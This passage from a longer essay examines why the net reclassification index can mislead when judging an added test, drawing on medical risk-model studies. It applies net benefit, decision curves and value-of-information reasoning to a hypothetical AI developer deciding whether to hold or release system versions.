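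Among the 40 unacceptable versions, the estimated risk rises for 24 and falls for 16, which contributes +0.20 to the category-free NRI. Among the 160 acceptable ones, it falls for 128 and rises for 32, which contributes +0.60. The total of 0.80 is twice the score of the informative test with δ₂ = 0.5. The IDI is also positive, at 0.09. Yet the AUC and all 200 decisions stay the same, and the estimates become less accurate, with the Brier score worsening from 0.140 to 0.151. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome (1 for unacceptable, 0 for acceptable).

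The two-category NRI is zero in this example because no version crosses the 25% threshold, but poor calibration can inflate that index too. The index measures the change in the sum of sensitivity and specificity. When estimates are well calibrated, that sum is highest when the threshold equals the share of systems that are unacceptable. A calibration error that has the same effect as moving the threshold towards that share therefore tends to raise the NRI.

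Another developer might have the same 25% threshold but only 10 unacceptable versions out of 200. A worthless evaluation raises the estimated risk of 40 versions from 10% to 30%, so the developer holds them all. The original estimate was right, since only 4 of the 40 are unacceptable. The NRI is still positive, at 4/10 − 36/190 = +0.21, even though the developer should have released all 40 under its threshold.

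A reclassification index can also fall when a model is corrected. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Recalibrating the model improved measures such as the Brier score, but at the recommended threshold of 10%, most summary measures of classification became markedly worse. One of these was based on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a two-category NRI for the correction would have been negative.

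### Noise on fresh data

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the model on separate data, but that doesn't stop the NRI from misleading. In *Net Reclassification Index*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this with a simulated group of 10,000 people. Each person had a baseline risk score for cardiovascular disease, one informative additional marker and four markers that were pure noise. The researchers fitted their models to 419 randomly chosen people and tested them on the other 9,581.

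| Added to the baseline score | Change in AUC | Category-free NRI | Two-category NRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One informative marker | +0.034 | 0.690 | 0.065 |
| Four useless markers | −0.012 | 0.129 | 0.023 |

Adding the useless markers lowered the AUC, as it should, but raised both versions of the NRI, with p-values below 0.001. Over 100 repetitions with different random samples, the category-free NRI was significantly positive 62% of the time and the two-category NRI 82% of the time, while the AUC never improved significantly.

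The 2015 blog post traces the category-free result to the shape of logistic regression, the usual method for building such models. Logistic regression adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). If a useless marker gets some weight by chance, it pushes people's log-odds up and down symmetrically. But on the probability scale, an estimate of 10% has far more room to rise than to fall, so a few large rises have to be balanced by many small falls to keep the average at 10%. Near 90% the pattern reverses, with a few large falls and many small rises.

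For example, if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, an estimate that starts at 10% falls about 64% of the time, and one that starts at 90% rises equally often. People who get the disease tend to start with higher estimates, so their estimates rise more often than other people's and the category-free NRI comes out positive. In a linear model, which lacks this asymmetry, the index averaged close to zero, but it should have been negative because the noise had made the predictions worse.

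The same drift probably contributes to the two-category result, which used a risk threshold of 1%. Lowering the estimates of many low-risk people moves some of them below 1%, and few of those people develop the disease.

Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, support the simulations with a theoretical example, proving that a miscalibrated model containing an uninformative marker has a positive NRI. They point out that poor calibration can't produce large gains in ROC-based measures, the Brier score or net benefit.

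The problem gets worse when the model is built from little data and many candidate markers. If a developer used regression to weight 15 benchmarks with results from only 30 past systems, some of the benchmarks would get weight by chance, and a positive NRI on the next batch of systems wouldn't show that the weight was justified.

### An unreliable significance test

Pencina and colleagues' significance test assumes that the NRI of a useless marker follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Heller (2022), in *A Modified Net Reclassification Improvement Statistic*, proved that the distribution for the category-free version is neither normal nor symmetric. Part of the statistic behaves like the product of two chance errors that tend to have the same sign, so it is positive on average.

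A test at the 5% level should have a false positive rate of 5% when the marker is useless. In Heller's simulations, the usual test's rate was 7.9% with 200 people and 12.9% with 500, so a larger sample made it less reliable. Using separate test data barely helped, with rates of 7.9% and 12.4%. Heller also cites earlier simulations with rates as high as 63%.

The choice of test can reverse a conclusion drawn from real patient data. Heller added blood testosterone to a model that used seven other markers to predict two-year survival in 418 men with advanced prostate cancer. The usual test gave a p-value of 0.046, but a valid test based on a modified index gave 0.490. Adding testosterone changed the men's estimated probabilities by only about 2 percentage points on average, whereas adding a count of tumour cells in the blood changed them by 9.5 points and was highly significant under the valid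 test. Heller recommends the modified index only for building models, because it does not account for decision thresholds or the benefits and drawbacks of acting.

Even when the test is valid, a statistically significant improvement may be small. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* cites Pencina's own observation that an NRI below 0.01 may be statistically significant. For the 200 versions, catching one more unacceptable version adds 0.025 to the NRI.

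### Drawing the categories

In the Framingham data, the NRI for HDL cholesterol halved when researchers replaced two treatment thresholds with one. The NRI varied even more with the choice of thresholds in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, which followed 5,878 people, of whom 209 had a coronary event. Adding a measure of calcium in the heart's arteries to the standard risk factors gave an NRI of 0.08 with one threshold at a five-year risk of 3%, 0.16 with one threshold at 10%, 0.25 with both thresholds, and 0.70 with no categories.

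Much of the category-free figure of 0.70 comes from changes in estimated risk too small to affect treatment. Among people who had no coronary event, 53% had a new estimated risk within 1% of the old one, and each of those changes counted in full.

Reading the NRI of 0.16 at the 10% threshold as a percentage of patients would also be badly wrong. Among people who had an event, the calcium measure correctly moved a net 40 above the threshold. Among those who had no event, it wrongly moved a net 156 above it. The number of correct classifications therefore fell by 116, or 2% of all participants. The NRI was still positive because 40 is a larger share of the 209 people who had an event than 156 is of the 5,669 who did not. Missing a heart attack may well be worse than treating someone needlessly, so the measure could still be worth using, but nobody could tell that from the 0.16.

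AI developers have even more freedom to choose risk categories, since few of them have published numerical risk thresholds. Suppose a team compares a new evaluation's results with the records of past systems and finds that a cut-off of 22% would have caught three systems that later caused harm. If the team adopts that cut-off and then calculates the NRI on the same systems, it credits the evaluation with catches that came from fitting the cut-off to those systems.

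Trying several cut-offs and reporting the best one has a similar effect. If a useless evaluation has an even chance of a positive NRI at each of four cut-offs, and the results are independent, at least one will be positive 94% of the time. Results at neighbouring cut-offs are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 50%. Van Calster and colleagues call the general problem "performance hacking" and advise researchers to publish their protocols in advance. For an added evaluation, the protocol would fix the threshold, the decision rule and the definition of an unacceptable system before anyone sees the results.

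### A heart attack study from 2025

In *Expression of nucleotide-binding oligomerization domain-like receptor protein 1*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an inflammation marker, NLRP1, in 245 patients who had emergency treatment for a heart attack. Within six months, 59 died of heart disease or had another serious event, such as a stroke or a second heart attack. When the researchers added NLRP1 to a model with three established blood markers, the IDI was 0.000 (p = 0.834), but the category-free NRI was 0.315 (p = 0.037).

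The category-free net reclassification improvement (NRI) can be well above zero while the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) is close to zero, because the NRI counts only the direction of each change in estimated risk, not its size. For example, the NRI would be about 0.32 if the estimated risk rose for 58% of the patients who had an event and 42% of those who didn't, and fell for the rest, even if each change were a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

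The version of the NRI that Qian and colleagues used has no risk categories, and its value of 0.315 is not a proportion of patients. It therefore does not show, as they concluded, that NLRP1 moved a considerable proportion of patients into more appropriate risk categories. They also compared the net benefit of the two models, which was similar at most thresholds and modestly higher with NLRP1 at thresholds between about 10% and 35%, a range they consider clinically relevant.

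NLRP1 may well carry some information, since it remained a significant predictor after the researchers adjusted for the other markers. The modest difference in net benefit is better evidence about treatment than the NRI is. But as in the Framingham study, the researchers built and assessed their models on the same people, so the difference would need confirmation in other patients.

In an extreme case, a new evaluation might raise an AI developer's risk estimate for every unacceptable version from 40% to 40.1% and lower it for every acceptable version from 10% to 9.9%. The category-free NRI would reach its maximum of 2, though no decision would change.

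Researchers still report these indices. Heller counted more than 800 citations of the NRI in the medical database PubMed between 2019 and 2021. *Unmasking residual cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 cholesterol study, cites the category-free NRI and the IDI as evidence of a "substantial further leap in reclassification power", though its models had roughly equal Brier scores.

### The defence and current guidance

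Defenders of reclassification measures accept many of these criticisms but think careful use can avoid the worst errors. *Clinical Risk Reclassification at 10 Years* (Cook, Demler and Paynter, 2017) examines how calibration and disease frequency affect the two-category NRI and the IDI. In the 2018 overview, Cook recommends checking calibration first, then building the reclassification table with thresholds that doctors already use or, where none exist, thresholds based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Cook would use the IDI only for well-calibrated models, warns that the category-free NRI may mislead, and makes calculating net benefit the final step.

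These precautions deal with most of the faults. Good calibration rules out the exaggerated estimates, and fixing thresholds in advance prevents a team from choosing one that makes its results look better. Reporting the two parts of the NRI separately would have shown the 156 false alarms in the calcium data. But with two categories, the parts are the changes in sensitivity and specificity, so a researcher who takes every precaution hardly needs the index.

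The sum gives more weight to each member of the rarer group, which some defenders also see as a merit. For the 200 versions, this weighting makes four wrongful holds count as much as one catch. That ratio fits a decision threshold of 20%, but the developer uses 25%.

Van Calster and colleagues go further than Cook and call the NRI an invalid measure of performance. They wrote their review for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces statistical guidance. The colleagues include Kerr and Vickers, who have both criticised the NRI, and Steyerberg, who helped Pencina develop its category-free version.

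A review of 32 performance measures criticizes the net reclassification improvement (NRI) as improper. A measure is proper if, on average, no set of estimates can score better than the correct probabilities. The review also requires a measure either to describe statistical performance alone or to account correctly for the consequences of different mistakes. Seventeen of the measures met both requirements. The review doesn't discuss the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) by name, but the IDI is based on the gap in average estimated risks, which the review classifies as improper.

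The duplicated benchmark would have been much less likely to mislead a reader who checked the four items that the review calls essential. The AUC and net benefit would not have changed. A calibration plot would have shown that only 43% of the versions with an estimated risk of 60% were unacceptable. The plot of estimated risks for each outcome group would have shown the groups moving apart, which looks like an improvement unless one also checks the calibration.

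Sensitivity and specificity are also improper at most thresholds, so Van Calster and colleagues allow them only as descriptions alongside the essential measures.

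## How should wrongful releases and wrongful holds be weighed?

A developer that holds every version with an estimated risk of 25% or more has already decided, perhaps without noticing, how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold. Let R be the cost of a wrongful release and H the cost of a wrongful hold. If a version has a probability q of being unacceptable, releasing it has an expected cost of q × R and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × H. The two are equal when q is at the decision threshold p, so

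p/(1 − p) = H/R

At a threshold of 25%, H/R is 1/3, so one wrongful release is as bad as three wrongful holds. At 10%, one wrongful release is as bad as nine wrongful holds, and at 1%, it is as bad as 99. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same rule for medical treatment and point out that only the ratio matters, so a developer doesn't have to estimate the absolute harm of either mistake.

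Each error should be weighed by the extra harm it causes compared with the right decision. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, illustrate this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, as do 15% of women with a detected cancer and 5% of women who have unnecessary surgery for a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers this risk by 80 percentage points, from 95% to 15%, and the threshold for surgery is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Holding an unacceptable AI system may also leave some risk, for instance if someone steals it, so R should include only the harm that holding would prevent.

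### Net benefit

Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of mistake on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of unacceptable versions the developer holds, FP (false positives) is the number of acceptable versions it holds, and n is the total number of versions. For the baseline battery, net benefit is 24/200 − (32/200) × 1/3 = 0.067. This is equivalent to holding about 13 of the 40 unacceptable versions with no wrongful holds.

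The formula indirectly counts the versions that the developer releases. There are always 40 unacceptable versions, so each additional catch is also one fewer wrongful release.

A battery should at least do better than no tests. Releasing all 200 versions has a net benefit of zero, and holding them all has a net benefit of 40/200 − (160/200) × 1/3 = −0.067. The baseline battery has a higher net benefit than either.

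Suppose the developer could use evaluation B instead of evaluation A. Like A, B raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.79. Among the unacceptable versions, 8 move up and 2 move down, as with A. Among the acceptable ones, 28 move up and 8 move down. B changes 46 decisions, compared with 34 for A, and its NRI is positive, at 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025. The last column below gives a weighted total of the mistakes, counting each wrongful hold as 1 and each wrongful release as 3.

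| | Wrongful releases | Wrongful holds | Net benefit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | 40 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Hold all | 0 | 160 | −0.067 | 160 |
| Baseline battery | 16 | 32 | 0.067 | 80 |
| Baseline plus A | 10 | 36 | 0.090 | 66 |
| Baseline plus B | 10 | 52 | 0.063 | 82 |

Adding A improves the developer's decisions, and adding B makes them slightly worse. Each prevents a net six wrongful releases, which count as much as 18 wrongful holds, but A causes only 4 additional wrongful holds, while B causes 20.

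The problem with B is the 36 versions it moves up. Only 8 of them (22%) are unacceptable, which is below the 25% threshold. With A, the figure was 36%. Moving these versions up prevents 24 units of harm but adds 28 wrongful holds, a net loss of 4. The 10 versions that B moves down include 2 unacceptable ones, for a net gain of 2.

B has some value, since 22% is twice the 11% rate among all the versions the developer would have released. But the expanded battery puts the risk of each of the 36 at 25% or more, which is too high on average. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that a model can have a better AUC but a worse net benefit because net benefit depends on calibration as well as ranking. If the same pattern appeared in more versions, the developer could correct the estimates instead of discarding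 B.

The verdict on B is also fragile. If 9 of the 36 had been unacceptable instead of 8, moving them up would have broken even. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They see confidence intervals as more useful for deciding whether to collect more data.

Net benefit as calculated here leaves out the effort of running a test. One way to judge whether a gain is worth that effort is to divide 1 by the gain, which gives the number of tests needed to find one more case. *Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a gain of 0.0114, which is worthwhile if doctors would accept 88 extra tests for each additional cancer found. Evaluation A raises net benefit by 0.023, so it is worthwhile if the developer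 would run it on 43 versions to catch one more unacceptable version.

### The weighted NRI

The NRI can be repaired by giving each kind of mistake its actual cost. If u is the share of versions that are unacceptable, then

weighted NRI = R × u × [P(up | unacceptable) − P(down | unacceptable)] + H × (1 − u) × [P(down | acceptable) − P(up | acceptable)]

With R = 3, H = 1 and u = 0.2, the weighted NRI is 3 × 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.07 for evaluation A and 0.09 − 0.8 × 0.125 = −0.01 for evaluation B. These are the savings per version, so over 200 versions A saves 14 units and B loses 2, as in the cost table. Dividing the weighted NRI by R gives the change in net benefit, which is +0.023 for A and −0.003 for B. Because R is positive, the two measures always have the same sign and so agree about whether an added test helps.

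The ordinary NRI counts each catch here as worth four wrongful holds instead of three. B's six extra catches therefore outweigh the 20 wrongful holds it adds, and its NRI is positive even though it makes this developer's decisions worse.

The NRI can also make a useful addition look harmful. Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, studied 1,938 women with suspected ovarian cancer, of whom 28% had the disease. Adding the blood marker CA-125 to a risk model gave a negative NRI but increased net benefit. With 28% of women ill, the NRI weights one additional cancer found the same as only 2.6 false alarms, whereas a doctor who operates once the risk of cancer reaches 10% would weight it the same as nine.

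### Decision curves

People can reasonably disagree about how much harm a wrongful release does relative to a wrongful hold. A decision curve shows how much this disagreement matters by plotting net benefit against the threshold for intervening, with comparison lines for intervening in every case and in none.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes 100 men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors could biopsy all 100 or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker. Using the marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses 3 cancers. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone has the higher net benefit, 0.167 against 0.164. At 20%, using the marker does, 0.095 against 0.063. The two options have equal net benefit at about 11%, so the marker helps only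 doctors who are relatively reluctant to do biopsies.

This marker has only two possible results, so the same men test positive whatever the threshold, and only the weight on unnecessary biopsies changes. But if a developer uses an estimated risk, lowering the threshold from 25% to 10% would also make it hold versions with an estimated risk of 15%, so it would have to recount the correct and wrongful holds before calculating net benefit.

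ADNEX shows what happens if a researcher skips the recount. Wynants and colleagues report its sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, in a data set where 41% of the women had a malignant tumour. The net benefits below are calculated from their figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit of ADNEX | Net benefit of advanced surgery for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
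| 10% | 97% | 70% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 0.29 | 0.00 |

If a researcher classified the women once, at the 41% threshold, and then applied the weight for a 6% threshold, the net benefit would be 0.34. ADNEX would look worse than operating on everyone, when it is actually better.

Rousson and Zumbrunn found a similar effect in a model predicting death from heart disease. They fixed its cut-off at 31%, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. As the doctor's own threshold moved away from 31%, the model's net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or no one.

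Van Calster and colleagues, in their review of 32 performance measures, report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of thresholds from 5% to 40% for the decision curve of ADNEX, a cancer model. A doctor with a 5% threshold would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations to treat one cancer, while a doctor with a 40% threshold would accept 3 for every 2 cancers. Of the 894 women in the review's data, 434 had cancer. At the recommended threshold of 10%, the model would select 414 of them for advanced surgery, along with 164 women without cancer.

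Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, this spares 296 women an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, for a net gain of 116. The model's net benefit is 0.44, against 0.43 for operating on everyone, and it is higher than that of both reference strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Doctors can therefore agree to use ADNEX without agreeing on a threshold, even though it underestimated the risk in these women.

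Net benefit curves that cross within the range are harder to compare. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, note that no summary measure is readily available for choosing between two models in that case, and propose a weighted average over the thresholds. For a release decision, reporting where the curves cross seems more useful, because an average would hide that the choice depends on how wrongful releases and wrongful holds are weighed.

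### Who chooses the weights for an AI release?

Developers currently decide mostly for themselves how to weigh wrongful releases against wrongful holds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification and in forms that are difficult to compare. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm is expected, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

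These thresholds also rarely show how much weight a developer gives a wrongful release relative to a wrongful hold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that requires its system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That limit applies to a test score, so it implies a relative weight only if someone knows how likely a system that answers 1 in 20 is to cause harm. The same developer says that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks found by a benchmark, for example if trusted users could do more for cyber defence than attackers could do with the model, but it gives no number for this comparison that outsiders could check.

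The choice of weights matters more when the two mistakes harm different people. A wrongful hold reduces the developer's revenue and helps its competitors. Much of the harm from a wrongful release falls on other people, although the public also loses when a useful system is held. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can give defenders access to a new system before its general release. Because the lab considers its own losses from delay, it may choose a shorter early-access period than would be best for society.

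Suppose the developer of the 200 versions considers a wrongful release as bad as three wrongful holds, while the public considers it as bad as ten. By the public's weights, the baseline decisions are as bad as 16 × 10 + 32 = 192 wrongful holds, which is worse than the 160 that would result from holding every version. Adding evaluation B reduces the total to 152, so the public might welcome the evaluation even though it made things worse by the developer's weights.

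But B's apparent value comes mostly from making the developer hold more versions, 82 instead of 56. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the developer could catch the same 30 unacceptable versions with the baseline battery alone by lowering its threshold to about 18%. It would then make about 54 wrongful holds, almost the same as the 52 with B. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) warns of this effect in medicine. If doctors use a threshold that is too high given the actual harms and benefits of treatment, a model that exaggerates everyone's risk can appear better than an accurate one because it leads them to treat more people. The remedy is to correct the threshold before judging the new test.

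Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker criteria, its competitors come under pressure to match it. They propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions indicate how bad a wrongful release might be, but they don't establish how much delay society should accept to prevent one.

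### Catastrophic harms

A single exchange rate between wrongful releases and wrongful holds is hardest to defend when the harm could be catastrophic. Net benefit counts every unacceptable system equally, whether it would help criminals steal money or help someone start a pandemic. It also averages over many decisions, and a good average is little reassurance if one mistake would be irreversible. The evidence needed to estimate the harm may not exist either.

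Anterola and colleagues partly address the first problem by using expected harm as the common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. This adjustment could also help weigh restricted releases. If restricting access removed 90% of the harm, wrongly giving an unacceptable version a restricted release would be as bad as 0.3 wrongful holds instead of 3. For biological attacks, however, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. Even for ordinary cybercrime, the estimate of annual damage they use ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the harm from a wrongful release were equally uncertain, a ratio of 3 to 1 could be as high as 30 to 1, and the threshold could fall from 25% to about 3%.

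Very large potential losses also change how much evidence a developer needs before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) links the required strength of evidence to the ratio between the losses from unsafe deployment and from needless delay, with 100 to 1 as an example. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be unacceptable, giving harmful answers to 1 in 100 test prompts, or acceptable, giving them half as often. By Kaur's formula, the developer would need about 220 independent prompts without a harmful answer to justify release at a ratio of 3 to 1, and about 915 at 100 to 1. If the unacceptable rate were 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate still half that, the 100 to 1 ratio would require about 920,000 prompts.

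These are good reasons to distrust a precise ratio, but a developer can't avoid weighing the two mistakes. Releasing a system that might be unacceptable implies some limit on how bad a wrongful release would be, and refusing to accept any risk would mean releasing nothing. Vickers and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a predicted risk can't guide a decision without a threshold to compare it with. They suggest asking which thresholds would clearly be too low or too high, instead of looking for one correct value. In their example, a urologist rules out biopsies for men with less than a 5% risk of aggressive cancer, partly because the biopsy itself causes an infection in about 4% of men. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%.

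A developer can likewise report the range of weights over which its conclusion about an added evaluation stays the same. In the table, the developer's decisions at its 25% threshold stay fixed, and only the number of wrongful holds that one wrongful release counts as changes.

| Cost of a wrongful release | Release all | Hold all | Baseline | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 160 | 48 | 46 | 62 |
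| 3 | 120 | 160 | 80 | 66 | 82 |
| 5 | 200 | 160 | 112 | 86 | 102 |
| 10 | 400 | 160 | 192 | 136 | 152 |
| 20 | 800 | 160 | 352 | 236 | 252 |

Evaluation A is better than B however the two errors are weighed, because it leads to the same number of wrongful releases and fewer wrongful holds. It also beats the baseline whenever a wrongful release is at least two-thirds as bad as a wrongful hold, so people who disagree strongly about the size of a catastrophe could still agree to add it. B beats the baseline only if a wrongful release is more than 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful hold.

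If a wrongful release is more than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful hold, holding every version does less harm than using any of these batteries with a 25% threshold. Someone who weighs wrongful releases that heavily should object to the threshold first. A developer that accepted the objection would lower its threshold, sort all 200 versions again with and without each evaluation, and recalculate the harm from the new decisions.

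## Can it be known in advance that an evaluation could change the decision?

To draw up a reclassification table or calculate net benefit, a developer needs the new evaluation's results on versions it already knows are acceptable or unacceptable. It often has to decide whether to build or run the evaluation before any such results exist. It can still list the possible results and work out what it would do after each one. If the developer would do the same thing every time, the evaluation has no value for that decision, however accurate it is.

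### The value of information

The value of information is how much seeing a result before choosing is expected to improve a decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). Engineers had been trying to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information, which depends only on probabilities, to problems beyond communications. Howard argued that these attempts were bound to fail because how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker also depends on the consequences.

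In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but learning the lowest rival bid is far more useful because the company could then bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low to be worth beating.

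Howard called perfect knowledge of an uncertain quantity "clairvoyance". No real investigation can be worth more than clairvoyance about the same quantity, so the value of clairvoyance is an upper limit on what to spend on investigating it. The company in the example shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge well under 1/96.

### A system with a 10% risk

Suppose a system has an estimated risk of 10% after the baseline battery. The developer's threshold is 25%, which implies that a wrongful release is as bad as three wrongful holds. Releasing this system then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 wrongful holds. A perfect evaluation would remove that loss, so no evaluation can be worth more than 0.30 wrongful holds for this decision.

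A new evaluation can change the decision only if some result would raise the estimated risk to at least 25%. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the system is unacceptable:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is the share of unacceptable systems that produce it divided by the share of acceptable systems that do. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a risk of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so raising the risk from 10% to 25% requires the odds to triple. A failed evaluation can do this only if an unacceptable system is at least three times as likely to fail as an acceptable one.

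Suppose 60% of unacceptable systems and 30% of acceptable ones fail evaluation C, while 60% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones fail evaluation D.

| Result | Chance of this result | New estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails C | 33% | 18% | Release |
| Passes C | 67% | 6% | Release |
| Fails D | 15% | 40% | Hold |
| Passes D | 85% | 5% | Release |

Evaluation C can never change this decision, although failing it nearly doubles the estimated risk. A developer that held the system after a failure would raise the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.39 wrongful holds. A saturated evaluation is the extreme case, since a result that every system produces has a likelihood ratio of 1.

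Evaluation D reduces the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.21. Of the remaining 0.21, 0.09 comes from the chance of holding an acceptable system that fails the evaluation, and 0.12 from the chance of releasing an unacceptable one that passes. Evaluation D is therefore worth the difference between 0.30 and 0.21, or 0.09 wrongful holds, and the developer should run it only if it costs less than that.

Two evaluations can be valuable together even if neither has value alone. Suppose the developer has another evaluation as strong as C, with results independent of C's within each group. A system that failed both would have an estimated risk of 31%, so the developer would hold it, and the expected cost would fall to about 0.27. Howard found a similar effect in the bidding example. Learning both the company's own cost and the lowest rival bid would add 29/96 to the expected profit, more than the sum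 of the 1/96 and 27/96 from learning each alone.

### Testing thresholds

Doctors face the same question when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for a patient's probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should test only if the probability is between the two, and then base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

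For an AI evaluation, the testing threshold is the lowest estimated risk at which failing would lead the developer to hold the system. If a system has a risk q below 25%, the value of evaluation D is the harm prevented by holding it when it is unacceptable and fails, minus the cost of holding it when it is acceptable and fails:

3 × 0.6q − 0.1(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above about 5%. At a risk of 25% or more, the developer would hold the system without the evaluation, so D helps only by letting the developer release a system that passes. Its value is then 0.9(1 − q) − 3 × 0.4q, which is positive when q is below about 43%.

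Evaluation D can therefore change the decision for systems with an estimated risk between 5% and 43%. If running it is as bad as 0.05 wrongful holds, it is worth running only between about 8% and 40%. Evaluation C can change the decision between 14% and 37%, if we ignore the burden of running it. A developer with many versions could use these ranges to choose which ones to test, since an expensive evaluation might be worth running on a version with an estimated risk of 20% and pointless on one at 2%.

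These calculations assume that an evaluation has only two possible results. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan points out that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds implicitly make the same assumption, although many medical tests give graded results. Mungan argues that this leads to too little testing. Evaluation C would give graded results if it also recorded how badly a system fails.

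| Result of C | Unacceptable systems | Acceptable systems | New estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails badly | 20% | 2% | 53% | Hold |
| Fails narrowly | 40% | 28% | 14% | Release |
| Passes | 40% | 70% | 6% | Release |

As before, 60% of unacceptable systems and 30% of acceptable ones fail. But the developer would now hold back a system that failed badly, which lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to about 0.26. Evaluation C looked worthless at a 10% risk only because the developer had reduced its results to pass or fail.

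### Better for every decision

Evaluation D is at least as good as the pass-or-fail version of C for any developer, whatever its threshold and starting risk. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines this relationship in general terms. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets someone achieve any expected losses that the other allows.

Adding random noise to the results of a more informative experiment can make it equivalent to a less informative one. For example, a developer could relabel a random 16% of the failures in D as passes and a random 24% of the passes as failures. The relabeled results would have the same failure rates as C, 60% and 30%. So the developer can achieve anything with D that it can achieve with C.

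Many evaluations can't be ranked in this way. Suppose 90% of unacceptable systems and 40% of acceptable ones fail evaluation E, which gives E the same AUC as D, 0.75. For the system with a 10% risk, E is worthless, because failing it would raise the risk only to 20% and the developer would still deploy. For a system with a 40% risk, which the developer would otherwise hold, E is worth 0.24 wrongful holds and D only 0.06, because passing E is much stronger evidence that a system is acceptable than passing D.

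*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possible states, such as acceptable and unacceptable, the two error rates are enough to describe the ranking. One evaluation is better for every decision only if its ROC curve never falls below the other's. The curves of D and E cross, so the choice between them depends on the developer's threshold and the risk it starts from. The 1951 paper also proves that a more informative experiment keeps its advantage when combined with other, independent experiments. Developers can't rely on that guarantee because AI evaluations often overlap.

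### Evidence that settles the action

In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) ask whether the existing evidence already determines what to do. They call a benchmark complete for a decision when all candidates with the same evidence require the same action. Suppose 40 versions of a system have identical results on the baseline battery, but 4 of them are unacceptable. The battery is incomplete because the developer should hold those 4 and release the other 36, but can't identify the 4 from the results.

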